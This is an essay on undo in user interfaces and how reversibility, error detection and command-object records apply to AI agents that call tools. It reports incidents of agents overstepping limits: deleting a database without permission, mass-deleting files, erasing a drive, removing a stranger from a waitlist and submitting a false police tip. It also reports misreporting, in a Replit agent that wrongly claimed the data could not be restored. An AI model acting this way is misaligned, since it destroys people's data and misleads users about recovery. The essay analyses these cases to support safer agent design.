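# Undo in user interfaces as a model for reversible AI agents

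## What undo does and what changes when an AI agent acts

Undo is a command that reverses an earlier action in a computer program. In a word processor, it can restore a deleted paragraph or remove a formatting change. Interface designers have also built related protections against mistakes, such as trash bins, delayed sending and confirmation dialogs. They designed nearly all of these tools for a person at a screen. Language models now also edit files, change databases and send messages, often while nobody watches. It is still unclear how much the existing tools help people reverse a model's mistakes.

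Four terms carry most of the theory. The *state* of a document is its content at a given moment. An *action* turns one state into another. The *history* is the ordered record of the actions so far, and the *inverse* of an action is a further action that exactly cancels its effect. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, in *Reflections on Undo*, work through a very small case. A person opens an empty page and takes two actions:

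- type "hi", after which the page reads: hi
- type "everybody", after which the page reads: hi everybody

The history now holds two actions. Undo applies the inverse of the later one by deleting "everybody", and the page reads "hi" again. If the person then chooses redo, the word comes back.

For redo to work, the editor must have kept the removed action, even though the page no longer shows it. Mancini and colleagues therefore separate the state of the document from the full state of the program, which includes whatever record undo needs. They call undo a meta-command because it acts on the record of commands, while ordinary commands act on the document. Programs differ in how they organise that record. A program can reverse typing a word by deleting it, but to reverse deleting a page, it needs a copy saved beforehand.

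### A function for the program, an intention for the person

In *Giving undo attention*, Abowd and Dix (1992) studied editors in which several people work on one document at the same time. "The last action" is ambiguous in such an editor, because a colleague may type something after a person makes a mistake but before that person presses undo. Abowd and Dix therefore treat undo as "a user intention to be supported by the system". The program's undo function operates on the history in a specific way, but the user intends to recover a past situation and can use any command that does so.

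People often recover from mistakes without an undo button. They backspace over a mistyped letter or drag a misplaced icon back to where it was. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, call this implicit undo and point out that it relies on small actions having small effects, which another small action can repair. But people use computers to get large effects from small actions. Someone who selects a whole document to change its font and accidentally hits delete needs an undo command to recover the text easily.

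If undo is an intention, what matters is which states a person can still reach. Mancini and colleagues offer a deliberately weak definition of undo as any system function that lets the user reach some past state. Research on automated planning has a similar test, repeated in *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky actions by AI agents. Under this test, an action is reversible if some sequence of further steps restores the state that preceded it. The test requires only that such a sequence exist, but to reverse the action, somebody must also find the sequence and be able to carry it out.

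Going back may also be impossible or not worth the trouble. The textbook *Human-Computer Interaction*, by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, distinguishes backward recovery, which returns to an earlier state, from forward recovery, which accepts the present state and works from there towards the goal. In its example, someone building a house of cards sneezes while placing a card on the seventh level, and cannot undo the sneeze but can only rebuild.

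Undo can restore an earlier state exactly and still not do what the user intended. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports recovery experiments on small test databases. In some cases, removing a table that an agent had created returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but also erased a row that another writer had added since.

### How undo became a standard command

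Several people invented undo separately. Moran (2013), whose dissertation *Interactive Time* has the fullest history of the command, identifies the first version as Revert, which took back the latest edit in FRESS, a text system at Brown University, in 1969. Warren Teitelman added UNDO to BBN-LISP, the programming environment that became Interlisp, in 1970. In *History of Interlisp*, he remembers this as the first undo in an editor, though Revert came a year earlier. In *Automated programmering*, Teitelman (1972) describes a programmer who removes a property from every member of a list called ELTS, realises that the list should have been ELEMENTS, and types UNDO to restore the property. A text editor at Stanford Research Institute gained a command named Oops in 1971. Teitelman moved to Xerox's Palo Alto research centre in 1972, and the centre's word processor, Bravo, had a single-step undo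 by 1974. Programmers from Bravo went on to Microsoft, which released Word with undo and redo in 1983. Two years earlier, the makers of a smaller word processor, VEDIT, had begun advertising an "Undo" key that restored a line. Apple's Macintosh let users undo almost any action from 1984. By 1986, Moran found, people complained about word processors that lacked a full undo.

Guidelines for interface design also include undo. Ben Shneiderman's list of golden rules dates from 1985, and the version in *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues, 2016) includes "Permit easy reversal of actions", partly because people who know that they can undo an error feel less anxious and explore more. Jakob Nielsen's widely taught usability heuristics contain a similar rule. Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics* recommends a clearly marked "emergency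 exit" for people who act by mistake, and the older wording, which Müller-Birn (2023) uses for teaching in *Heuristic Evaluation*, adds "Support undo and redo". In both lists, the person who makes the mistake is also the person who wants to get out of it.

### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, often over many steps without a person watching. A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that offers it a list of tools, such as tools for reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, known as a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

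*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's epistemic state, meaning its context and accumulated information, from the world state, meaning the changes its actions have made outside. The context is only text, so a developer can easily roll it back by deleting, say, the last ten steps and letting the model continue from there. Any files the agent overwrote in those steps stay overwritten, and whether anyone can restore them depends on the actions that changed them.

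One example will serve throughout. A small company asks an agent to tidy its customer list, and the agent makes four tool calls:

1. It edits a file that holds the list, merging entries that look like duplicates.
2. It deletes a folder of old exports, which are copies of the list from earlier years.
3. It updates rows in a shared table that the company's sales staff also use.
4. It emails the customers whose details have changed.

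All four calls finish without a tool reporting an error. The sales staff keep working in the shared table, and some customers read their email. Later somebody finds that part of the tidying was wrong.

### The five steps of recovery

Recovering from a mistake takes five steps. Someone acts, someone notices the result is wrong, someone chooses what to reverse, someone or something reverses it, and someone checks the outcome. According to Thimbleby (1991), undo is useful only if the user knows about the mistake and it is possible to undo it. Discussions of undo tend to concentrate on the reversal, but even a flawless undo command doesn't help a user who never realises there is something to undo.

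In a word processor, one person types, sees the page change, decides the change was wrong, presses the undo button and checks the page again. The program only performs the reversal. This all takes a few seconds, and hardly anyone experiences it as separate steps. Still, people can have trouble choosing what to undo and checking the result. According to Dix and colleagues, early versions of Word counted every typed character as a separate action, so a person who had accidentally typed over a selected passage could undo only the last keystroke. Mancini and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced Word users had great difficulty working out what undo would do in some contexts. People coped because they could see on the page what had happened.

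When an agent acts, these jobs come apart.

| Step | In a word processor | When an agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The person typing | The agent |
| Notice | The same person, looking at the page | The agent, a monitoring program, the person who delegated the task, or an affected outsider |
| Choose what to reverse | The same person, usually the latest action | The agent, the monitoring program or the person who delegated; an outsider can usually only ask |
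| Reverse | The program | Whoever has the saved data and the authority to write it back |
| Check the result | The same person, looking at the page | Any of the four, each seeing a different part of it |

The agent is the obvious first candidate, since it has the results of its own tool calls in its context. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a Rollback tool and tells it to go back when, for example, recent actions repeat without progress, contradict earlier findings or rest on an assumption that now looks wrong. These are all signs that the agent is stuck, and they do not cover an agent that causes damage while making what it considers good progress. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's ordinary interface, mentions such a case, in which an agent asked to organise a directory may complete the task but silently overwrite files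 the user wanted to keep.

A separate program can monitor an agent's work. In STRATUS, as *POLAR* describes it, an Undo Agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, and a severity score determines whether each batch of work is kept or undone. This suits measurable damage, but it would probably miss a mistaken merge of two customers' records, because the merged record looks like any other.

That leaves the person who delegated the task, the only one of the four likely to know what a good result looks like. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the old usability rule to this person. It recommends a chronological log of everything the agent did, an Undo button beside each reversible action and a plain statement where undo is impossible, as with a sent email. The user of a word processor watches the page change, but this person reads a log afterwards, and the log may be very long.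 According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the coding agent Claude Code allegedly destroyed a developer's files at a rate of more than 450 a second. The request also doesn't always suggest where to look. The professor in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also lost a year of lecture notes, and someone who has asked for new page numbers has little reason to check that the notes still exist.

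Sometimes the person most likely to notice an agent's mistake has no access to the system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of such failures, describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while testing what it could do on a booking service. When the user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. The member had no connection with the agent, its user or the request.

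The waitlist case also shows how much harder reversal becomes when an agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi argue that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo the call, and they set three requirements for exact restoration. Something must have recorded the prior state in full. The party restoring that state must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A person using ordinary undo in a private document meets all three without thinking about them, but an agent can fail any of them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, so there was no saved copy to restore. In the waitlist case, the agent had the authority to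 remove a member but no way to put the member back.

To estimate how common the hard cases are, Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 real agent tools into five classes by how far someone could reverse their effects. Of the 203 tools outside the mildest class, they put 115 in the most severe, which includes any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, the new ratings matched only 75. Of the other 73 ratings, 67 put the tool in a more severe class than the draft had.

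## Who notices the mistake, and how soon

How much people can recover after a mistake depends partly on how soon someone notices it. If the company in the example learns of a bad merge within a minute, it can put the old file back and lose nothing. After a week, the sales staff will have made their own changes to the shared table, and some customers will have replied to the emails.

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how people discover their own errors. Their results help explain why undo works well for typing but may work badly for a plan that was wrong from the start.

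### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and examined about 1,000 incidents. In one example, a driver means to go to the fish store but drives home out of habit, because the two routes are almost the same. Another example comes from an experimental text editor. If a writer tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode, the keystrokes deleted the entire manuscript and then removed the ability to undo. The writer would presumably notice at once but be unable to undo the deletion.

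Other errors begin earlier, in the plan. In *Prospective issues for error detection*, Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005) use making coffee to distinguish slips, lapses and mistakes. Absent-mindedly pouring milk into the machine instead of water is a slip. Forgetting to make the coffee is a lapse. Boiling the water before putting it in the machine is a mistake, because the person did exactly what they planned and the plan was wrong.

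An agent tidying a customer list can go wrong in similar ways, whatever the cause inside the model. Writing a phone number into the postcode column would resemble a slip, and skipping the last fifty rows would resemble a lapse. The agent would make a mistake, in the psychologists' sense, if it decided that any two entries with the same surname and address must be the same customer. It would then carry out every merge correctly, but combine a father and daughter who live together into one record.

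### Comparing the result with the intention

People discover errors by comparing what they intended with what they see or feel they have done. Norman observed that people notice some slips just before making them, but too late to stop. From this he concluded that the mechanism that monitors behaviour is separate from the one that selects and carries out actions.

Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) uses a diary study of nearly 600 errors to describe how people find them. In action-based detection, the action itself feels wrong, as when a typist knows without looking at the screen that a finger hit the wrong key. In outcome-based detection, the result looks wrong. Sellen also describes limiting functions, obstacles that stop a person from continuing, such as a door that won't open because the key is wrong. Sometimes another person has to point out the error.

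In Sellen's 1990 diary study, seventy-five people recorded their errors through the day. They discovered 39.5% of all the errors from outcomes, 11.2% from the actions themselves, 7.6% through limiting functions and 15.6% through other people. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which people mostly discovered by remembering what they had meant to do. A diary can contain only errors that somebody discovered, so these figures don't show how many go unnoticed.

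Blavier and colleagues explain that to notice a wrong outcome, a person must have some expectation about the result, be able to perceive the effect, monitor the surroundings well enough, and connect the surprise with something they did. In a word processor, all of this takes almost no effort.

Comparing an action with its intention doesn't reveal a mistaken plan, at least at first, because the two match. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), a page in an aviation safety reference, explains that when someone applies the wrong rule, "the immediate response is that you got what you asked for." The psychologist James Reason, in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, warned that mistakes can "pass unnoticed for long periods" and that people may argue about them even once they are noticed. For example, two salespeople might disagree about whether a couple's two accounts are duplicates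 or should both be kept.

### How many errors people catch

Several researchers have counted how many errors people notice. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, gave people two statistics problems and recorded which of their own errors the participants found. Allwood ran a similar study in 1984, and Rizzo and colleagues (1987) set people tasks in a database. Zapf and colleagues (1994), in *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design*, studied computer users in the field and in the laboratory.

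| Study | Task | Errors that people detected |
|---|---|---|
| Allwood and Montgomery | Statistics problems | 25 of 56 (45%) |
| Allwood (1984) | Statistics problems | 69% overall: 87% of errors in execution, 52% of errors in choosing a method |
| Rizzo and colleagues | Finding and combining items in a database | 1,097 of 1,277 (86%) |
| Zapf and colleagues, field study | Working with computers | 96.5% |

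The share of errors that people notice ranges from under half to nearly all, and the kind of work probably explains much of the difference. Zapf and colleagues found a lower rate in their laboratory experiments than in the field, and errors in complex tasks were harder to detect. The field rate may also be somewhat too high, because observers can count an error that a worker missed only if they recognise it themselves, and both might miss a subtly wrong plan.

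Allwood's two percentages fit the idea that people catch slips more readily than mistakes. The evidence from Rizzo and colleagues is more mixed. In one of their two conditions, people missed 5% of slips and lapses but 32% of the mistakes they made while reasoning through an unfamiliar problem. In the other condition the figures were close, at 16% and 18%, but people found the two kinds of error in very different ways. They recognised 72% of slips and lapses suddenly and directly, but only 15% of the mistakes in reasoning. They found most of the other reasoning mistakes because some result looked odd, without at first knowing why.

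Allwood and Montgomery's participants most often found their errors because a calculation had produced an extreme value. If people find mistakes mainly through odd results, they are more likely to miss a mistake that produces an ordinary-looking one. For example, they would notice a mean age of 340 but might miss a mean age of 43 that should have been 34.

People also fail to correct many of the errors they notice. SKYbrary reports that people detect, on average, 86% of their own errors in routine actions, 73% of misapplied rules and 70% of errors in reasoning about unfamiliar situations. They both detect and correct only about 70%, 50% and 25%, respectively. SKYbrary does not name the studies behind these averages, so they are best treated as rough estimates. The drop is steepest for reasoning errors, where a person may know that something is wrong without knowing which step to undo.

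Telling people to check their work has limited benefit. When Allwood and Montgomery told participants to check each step after completing it, the instruction eliminated nine errors, but participants tended to follow it routinely or superficially, much as people click through familiar warnings.

Another person can be better at noticing a mistake than the person who made it. Blavier and colleagues describe research on operators who had misdiagnosed a fault and became so fixed on their own explanation that only an outsider could spot the error. In another study they cite, observers detected mistakes more easily than slips, the reverse of the usual pattern. Office workers also rely on help, though more often to deal with an error than to notice it. In *Error handling in office work with computers*, a field study of 1,155 errors among 198 clerical employees in Germany, the employees spent about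 a tenth of their computer time handling errors, and more than 11% of the errors required support such as a co-worker, an advisory service or a manual.

In 1994, Zapf and colleagues found that the computer helped detect no more than 22% of all errors, and that half of all errors could be detected only by the users. A program of that period could reject an invalid file name, but it could not detect that the user had meant a different file.

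### The traces people leave when they notice

When somebody presses undo, the program can record the moment they decided something was wrong. Akers, Simpson and colleagues, in *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* (2009), used those moments to find where software confused people. They gave 35 people fifteen minutes to model a bridge or a room in Google SketchUp, a 3D drawing program. The program logged every undo and erase, and participants could press a button to report a difficulty. Afterwards, each participant watched short video clips of these moments and explained to a partner what had happened.

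In *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications*, Akers, Jeffries and colleagues (2012) identified 95 separate usability problems, and three raters judged how severe each one was. Undo and erase events revealed 74 of the 95, including 23 of the 25 severe ones. The report button revealed 22 severe problems, so people's corrections were about as informative as their reports, even though participants had spent twenty minutes learning how to report problems. Participants gave 52 explanations for undoing something without reporting it. In 30 they blamed themselves and not the software, in 16 they said the problem was too minor, and in six they said they had forgotten.

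Those numbers call for a little caution, because Akers and colleagues counted a problem as found if even one participant ran into it once during a clip, and 35 of the 215 instances they recorded were unrelated to the undo or erase that triggered the clip. But pressing undo was a reliable sign of trouble. None of the undo clips in SketchUp was a false alarm, whereas many of the erase clips showed people tidying away construction lines. One participant tried to move an object, saw nothing happen and pressed undo anyway to make sure nothing had changed. When Akers and colleagues repeated the comparison in Adobe Photoshop with 24 people, undo revealed as many severe problems as self-reporting did, and 5 of 102 undo clips were false alarms.

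In a further experiment with 48 Photoshop users, their method did worse than ordinary usability testing at finding problems where people failed to discover a feature, and possibly where they chose a poor strategy. Someone who reaches a goal by a clumsy series of correct steps sees nothing to undo. A wrong result also doesn't prompt an undo if the person hasn't noticed it, and the severity scale in the SketchUp study put "wrong result not noticed" in its highest category for impact, alongside data loss.

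Counting undo commands also misses the changes that people reverse by other means. In *A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking*, Yoon and Myers (2014) analysed 1,460 hours of detailed editing logs from 21 programmers. They found 15,095 cases in which a piece of code was returned to an earlier state by any method, or 10.3 an hour. The cases ranged in size from a single character to thousands. Programmers did 34% of this backtracking by hand, deleting or retyping code. In 9.5% of cases, they reversed an earlier change while keeping later ones, which ordinary undo could not have done.

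People who work directly on a document seem to reverse small changes all the time, though not always to correct a mistake. Programmers also try something out and then put the code back. Someone who delegates the work to an agent and reads the log in the evening makes none of these small reversals, so the agent has to make them itself or leave the errors in place.

### What an agent can see of its own work

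A person editing a file on screen sees the result without doing anything further. An agent learns the effect of an action only from what the tool returns, and a tool that edits a file may return just a message that the edit succeeded. To see the changed file, the agent has to make another tool call, which it will do only if its instructions or its own reasoning prompt it to.

A person can also check a document against what they wanted, even if they couldn't have described it precisely until they saw something wrong. An agent has only a written request and its own reading of it. If an agent merging rows in a list has misread "duplicate", it can inspect every merged row and find each one as it intended. The list's owner has more chances to notice the mistake because they will use the list later and be affected by any errors, while the agent's run usually ends when the task does.

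Agents do have some advantages over people. An agent can have a complete log of its actions, including each exact command and the response, while few people could list their last forty edits. It can run tests, if somebody has written any, and compare ten thousand rows after every change, which a person would find tedious. But it may not check carefully. The participants in the statistics experiment also checked when told to, and an agent that judges its merges by the same rule that produced them will keep approving them.

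One remedy is to have a second model check the agent's actions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, observe that an agent normally adds every intermediate thought to its record, correct or not, so later steps build on early errors. In their design, GA-Rollback, one model, the generator, interacts with the environment. Another, the assistant, examines each action and triggers a rollback if it judges the action incorrect, so the generator does not need to notice its own error.

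Li and colleagues report significant improvements over several strong baselines on three widely used benchmarks, and find that they can add the method to other agent designs. This is good evidence that outside checking can improve an agent's work. But a better task score combines how often the assistant spots an error, how often it objects to a good action, and how well the generator does on its next attempt. A company deciding whether to trust such an assistant with its customer list would want these measured separately. It would also want the assistant to object before an email goes out, because rolling back the generator's record afterwards does not recall the email.

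The human evidence gives some reason to expect a second model to help most with mistaken plans, since outsiders are not committed to the original diagnosis. But two models given the same request, and perhaps the same training, may misread it in the same way. A second model is most useful when it has information the first lacked.

A checker can also refer suspected mistakes to a person. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes an agent that processes job-completion forms for a cleaning service and decides whether each form updates an existing record or becomes a new one. A wrong choice could overwrite a good record and affect people's pay. CJ Combs, a consultant on the project, added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary store and looks for duplicates and signs of overwriting. It notifies an employee, who can undo the change. STRATUS instead triggers the reversal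 automatically, based on its severity score.

### Three incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, wrote on X that an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted a database without permission. The agent generated messages that described its action as a "catastrophic error in judgment" and incorrectly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Replit's checkpoints, which are saved states of a project, made it possible to reverse the damage. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated the claim about the data, and that the company had since made the agent search Replit's documentation before answering.

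Here the agent acknowledged the deletion but got the remedy wrong. The second error could easily have done more harm, because a person who believes recovery is impossible may stop trying. People are used to finding out whether undo works by pressing it. Lemkin had to ask the agent, whose answer was a language model's guess rather than information from the system. Replit's fix gives the agent better information, but a visible list of checkpoints would let users check without relying on the agent.

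A case from July 2026 went better in one respect. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's account on Reddit. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands. While working on the database's structure, the agent ran a command from Prisma, a database tool, that needs a scratch ("shadow") database to empty and rebuild. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database, which Prisma emptied and began to rebuild from outdated files.

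A few minutes later, the agent broke from its routine progress reports to write that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The reset had affected all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and two tables were gone because the outdated files did not describe them. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and data kept elsewhere, but the site still needed an unplanned rebuild.

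The error looks much like what Norman called a mode error, in which a person misclassifies the situation and does something that would have been right in a different one. Here, the command was suitable for a scratch database. The error was also easy to notice, since empty tables are about as extreme a result as a database can produce. This is a single case, told by the person it happened to, but it shows that an agent can detect its own destructive action within minutes and report it without being asked. Early detection did not save the data, because Prisma had already run. What the developer could recover depended on copies that existed before the agent started.

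The third incident took far longer to come to light. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Fortune reported that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

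Claude Haiku 4.5 is a smaller model than Opus 5, which may partly explain why one mistake was noticed within minutes and the other after months. The situations also differed. An emptied database interferes with the work in progress, so the agent that caused the damage was likely to notice it. Submitting a web form normally produces only a confirmation, with no sign of a problem. The police were the ones who could see the result, and they had no particular reason to suspect that an odd tip came from an AI company's test. Anthropic may well have had a log of the submission all along, but a person or program would have had to check it for the right thing to find the error.

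### When automated checks are faster

People have an advantage over agents mainly when they are watching. They don't watch much of an agent's work, and even an attentive person can be too slow. In the previous section's example, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a person who took ten seconds to understand what was happening and stop it would have lost more than 4,600 files. A program that halted the agent after 100 deletions would have acted in about a fifth of a second.

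Automated checks may also be better than people at finding what is missing. Blavier and colleagues note that people find omissions harder to detect than other slips, and that some remain largely invisible. Software can compare complete inventories taken before and after the agent's work. For the customer list, a program could count the rows, confirm that every old email address still appears somewhere, and flag any deleted export that had no other copy. It could repeat these checks after every tool call, which nobody would do by hand.

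Such checks depend on somebody having foreseen what might go wrong. Zapf and colleagues found that computers helped with at most 22% of errors, but that finding is too old to apply to software that contains a language model, which can read a customer's notes and flag a merge that no row count would catch. They also found that errors in complex planning were the hardest for a computer to help detect, and this probably remains more relevant. A checker can recognise that the father and daughter are two people only if something it can read shows this, such as different birth dates.

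If nothing reveals that the agent has wrongly merged a father's record with his daughter's, the mistake remains until someone who knows the family notices it. That might be a salesperson who has spoken to them both, or the daughter herself, who receives the agent's email about her changed details, sees her father's name at the top and writes back to complain. The company cannot take that email back, but without it the wrong merge might have stayed in the list for years.

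## Recording actions so that they can be reversed: the command pattern

When the daughter's complaint arrives, the company knows which merge to reverse. It still needs the two original records, which it cannot work out from the merged one, so a program must have saved them before the merge. Programmers of drawing programs and word processors faced the same problem decades ago. Their usual solution is the command object, a stored record of one action together with the code to perform and reverse it.

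### What a command object stores

Myers and Kosbie (1996), in *Reusable Hierarchical Command Objects*, describe the command objects in Amulet, a toolkit for building graphical programs. They credit the idea to MacApp, an earlier toolkit for the Macintosh. In most toolkits of the time, choosing a menu item ran a procedure that left no record. Amulet instead creates an object with standard places to store the new value, the old value, the thing modified and the menu or button that started the action. The object also has a DO method that performs the action and an UNDO method that reverses it.

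Suppose a person selects a blue circle and chooses yellow from a menu:

1. The program creates a change-colour command and notes which circle it applies to.
2. The DO method saves "blue" as the old value and "yellow" as the new one, and recolours the circle.
3. The program puts the command on top of a stack, which serves as the history.
4. When the person presses undo, the program takes the top command and runs its UNDO method. For a simple property such as colour, this swaps the old and new values, so the circle turns blue and a second swap would make it yellow again.

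The undo button works the same way for every kind of action because each reversible command has its own UNDO method. Other commands have no UNDO method, and one of Myers and Kosbie's examples is saving a file. Amulet still lists the save in the history but greys it out, so the user can see that it happened and cannot be undone.

One action by a person often requires several by the program. Choosing Cut from a menu means tracking the mouse, updating the menu and removing an object from the window. Amulet gives each of these its own command and links them in a hierarchy with Cut at the top. The history lists only Cut, and undoing it also undoes the commands beneath it. Similarly, someone changing a font in a dialog box may set the size and style separately, but the history holds a single Change Font command, which runs when they press OK.

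### Why an inverse needs the prior state

Some commands don't contain enough information to be reversed. In *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, Prakash and Knister give the example of DelChar(10), which deletes the character at position 10. To reverse it, the editor must reinsert that character, but the command doesn't record what it was. The editor therefore has to store DelChar(10, c), where c is the deleted character.

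A program can undo an insertion without a saved copy, but to undo an action that deletes or overwrites content, it must save the old content before the action runs. Merging two customers overwrites their records, so the command "Merge customers 14 and 87", like DelChar(10), doesn't hold enough information to be undone. It contains neither customer's details.

A command must also save everything it changes, including side effects. *A Temporal Model for Multi-Level Undo and Redo* (Edwards, Igarashi and colleagues) points out that the programmer must therefore know all the side effects when writing the command. This was a problem in Flatland, an electronic whiteboard that lets people attach extra behaviours to parts of the board. When a map-drawing behaviour is attached, the software replaces each line a person draws with two parallel lines, to look like a street. The programmer who wrote the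 line-drawing command could not have allowed for this, since somebody might write the map behaviour years later.

Edwards and colleagues considered two solutions. The first was to store only what the person drew and replay those strokes through the behaviours to reconstruct an earlier state. But a behaviour might do any amount of computation, so going far back could be very slow. They instead chose to make each behaviour record its own changes as further commands. The street then takes four commands: draw the original line, remove it, and draw two new ones. People would want to undo the whole street at once, so Flatland groups the four commands into a transaction and reverses them together.

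An agent's tools can have the same problem. A database may run a "trigger", a small program that updates other tables whenever a row changes, and the agent may have no information about it. A tool that runs arbitrary terminal commands is even harder to reverse, because its argument can be a whole program, and no one could write a single UNDO method in advance that would work for every program.

### Storing inverses or storing snapshots

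Another approach is to save a copy of the whole state before each action and restore that copy to undo the action. According to Prakash and Knister, databases typically recover from saved checkpoints, while editors run inverse operations because that is usually more efficient.

The difference in storage can be large. Suppose the customer list has 10,000 entries of 200 bytes each, so the file is 2 megabytes, and the agent merges 40 pairs one at a time. Saving the two original entries before each merge takes 16 kilobytes in total, while copying the whole file each time takes 80 megabytes. Software can reduce that second total by storing unchanged content only once, but it still has to find out what changed. Snapshots are more convenient for going back a long way, because the program can restore the file in one step, whereas with inverses it has to reverse each later action in turn.

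An inverse depends on how well its author understood the action, and one missing or faulty inverse can make it impossible to undo the actions before it. A snapshot doesn't require understanding the action. If a terminal command changes thirty files in a folder, a snapshot of the folder covers all thirty. But it covers nothing outside the folder, and restoring it also removes any later work inside.

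OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), records both operations and snapshots. Whenever the agent creates, changes or deletes a file through its own tools, OpenDev logs the operation with the file's earlier content. It also takes a snapshot of the project folder at every step that modifies files, using the storage system of Git, a program that keeps successive versions of a project. Undo mainly uses a log that holds only the last 50 operations, on the reasoning that users rarely want to go back more than a dozen or so. That limit seems right for someone who checks the work as it happens. But someone who returns after an agent has changed 300 files may well want the first of them back, and would need the snapshots or the longer log that OpenDev keeps on disk.

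Snapshots of a computer's files cannot restore data held elsewhere. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and running processes together with changes made through remote services, and notes that those services may offer neither snapshots nor undo operations. When a service offers neither, the agent's developer has to construct an action's inverse from the tools it provides.

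### A tool call is half a command object

Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. A program called a server lists the tools it offers, and the agent's program, the client, calls a tool by sending its name and arguments. In the standard's example, the name is get_weather and the argument is the location, New York. The server returns content and can mark the call as failed.

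A tool call already resembles a command object. It records one action with the values needed to perform it, and the client can put it in an ordered history. But the standard format has no field for the previous state or for an inverse action. If an agent calls a tool to set customer 52's phone number, the arguments hold the new number, and the old one is lost unless the agent looked it up first and the client kept the result.

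The agent's developers can add the missing prior state to the record of each tool call. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) records the tool's name, its arguments, the result and any error, along with references to saved versions of the workspace from before and after the call. To go back, it restores the saved files and reads the earlier results from its log instead of running the tools again. For files in the workspace, each record is a command object that includes the prior state.

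Few research systems go this far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that 27 of 435 works had any mechanism for rollback. Some of those 27 only revert a fact in the agent's memory, while others reverse a change in the outside world. The survey also stresses that a system can reverse an action only if it recorded the necessary information when it acted, much as a text editor must save a character before deleting it to be able to undo the deletion.

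### Hints about what a tool does

MCP does let a server attach some optional hints to each tool. Apart from a display title, there are four:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add to them | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
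| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside people or systems | True |

The assumed values are pessimistic, so a client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as able to destroy data and reach the outside world. Clients differ in how strictly they follow these values, according to the maintainers' March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

Only the read-only hint shows whether there is anything to undo. The others don't reliably indicate whether a call can be reversed. A tool that moves a file to a trash folder might reasonably count as destructive, though anyone could move the file back. A tool that posts a public message only adds something, but people who have read the message will still know what it said after it is deleted. The idempotent hint helps a client decide whether to retry a failed call. Setting a phone number twice has the same effect as setting it once,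 but the old number is lost either way. (*Revisable by Design* uses "idempotent" differently, for actions that do not change the world at all.) No hint specifies which tool would reverse the call, what to save beforehand, who has permission to restore it or how long the service keeps deleted data.

The hints may also be false, since a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Under the standard, clients should therefore never base decisions on hints from a server they do not trust. While the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a label it could not rely on. The compromise was to keep the labels, call them hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

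Many servers supply no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 randomly chosen working servers, which had 2,766 tools between them. Of those tools, 1,626 (58.8%) had no hints. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none, which suggests that labelling depends on whether developers know about the hints. Several groups have proposed new hints, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for July's revision lists no change to the existing set.

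### Five classes of reversibility

The five classes that Waghmare and Sufi proposed in November 2026 describe recovery directly. The 536 tools in their registry come from 20 MCP servers:

| Class | What recovery would take | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes no outside state | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded prior state that no outsider has seen altered | 31 (5.8%) |
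| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable result | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible, as with disclosed information or data destroyed without a copy | 115 (21.5%) |

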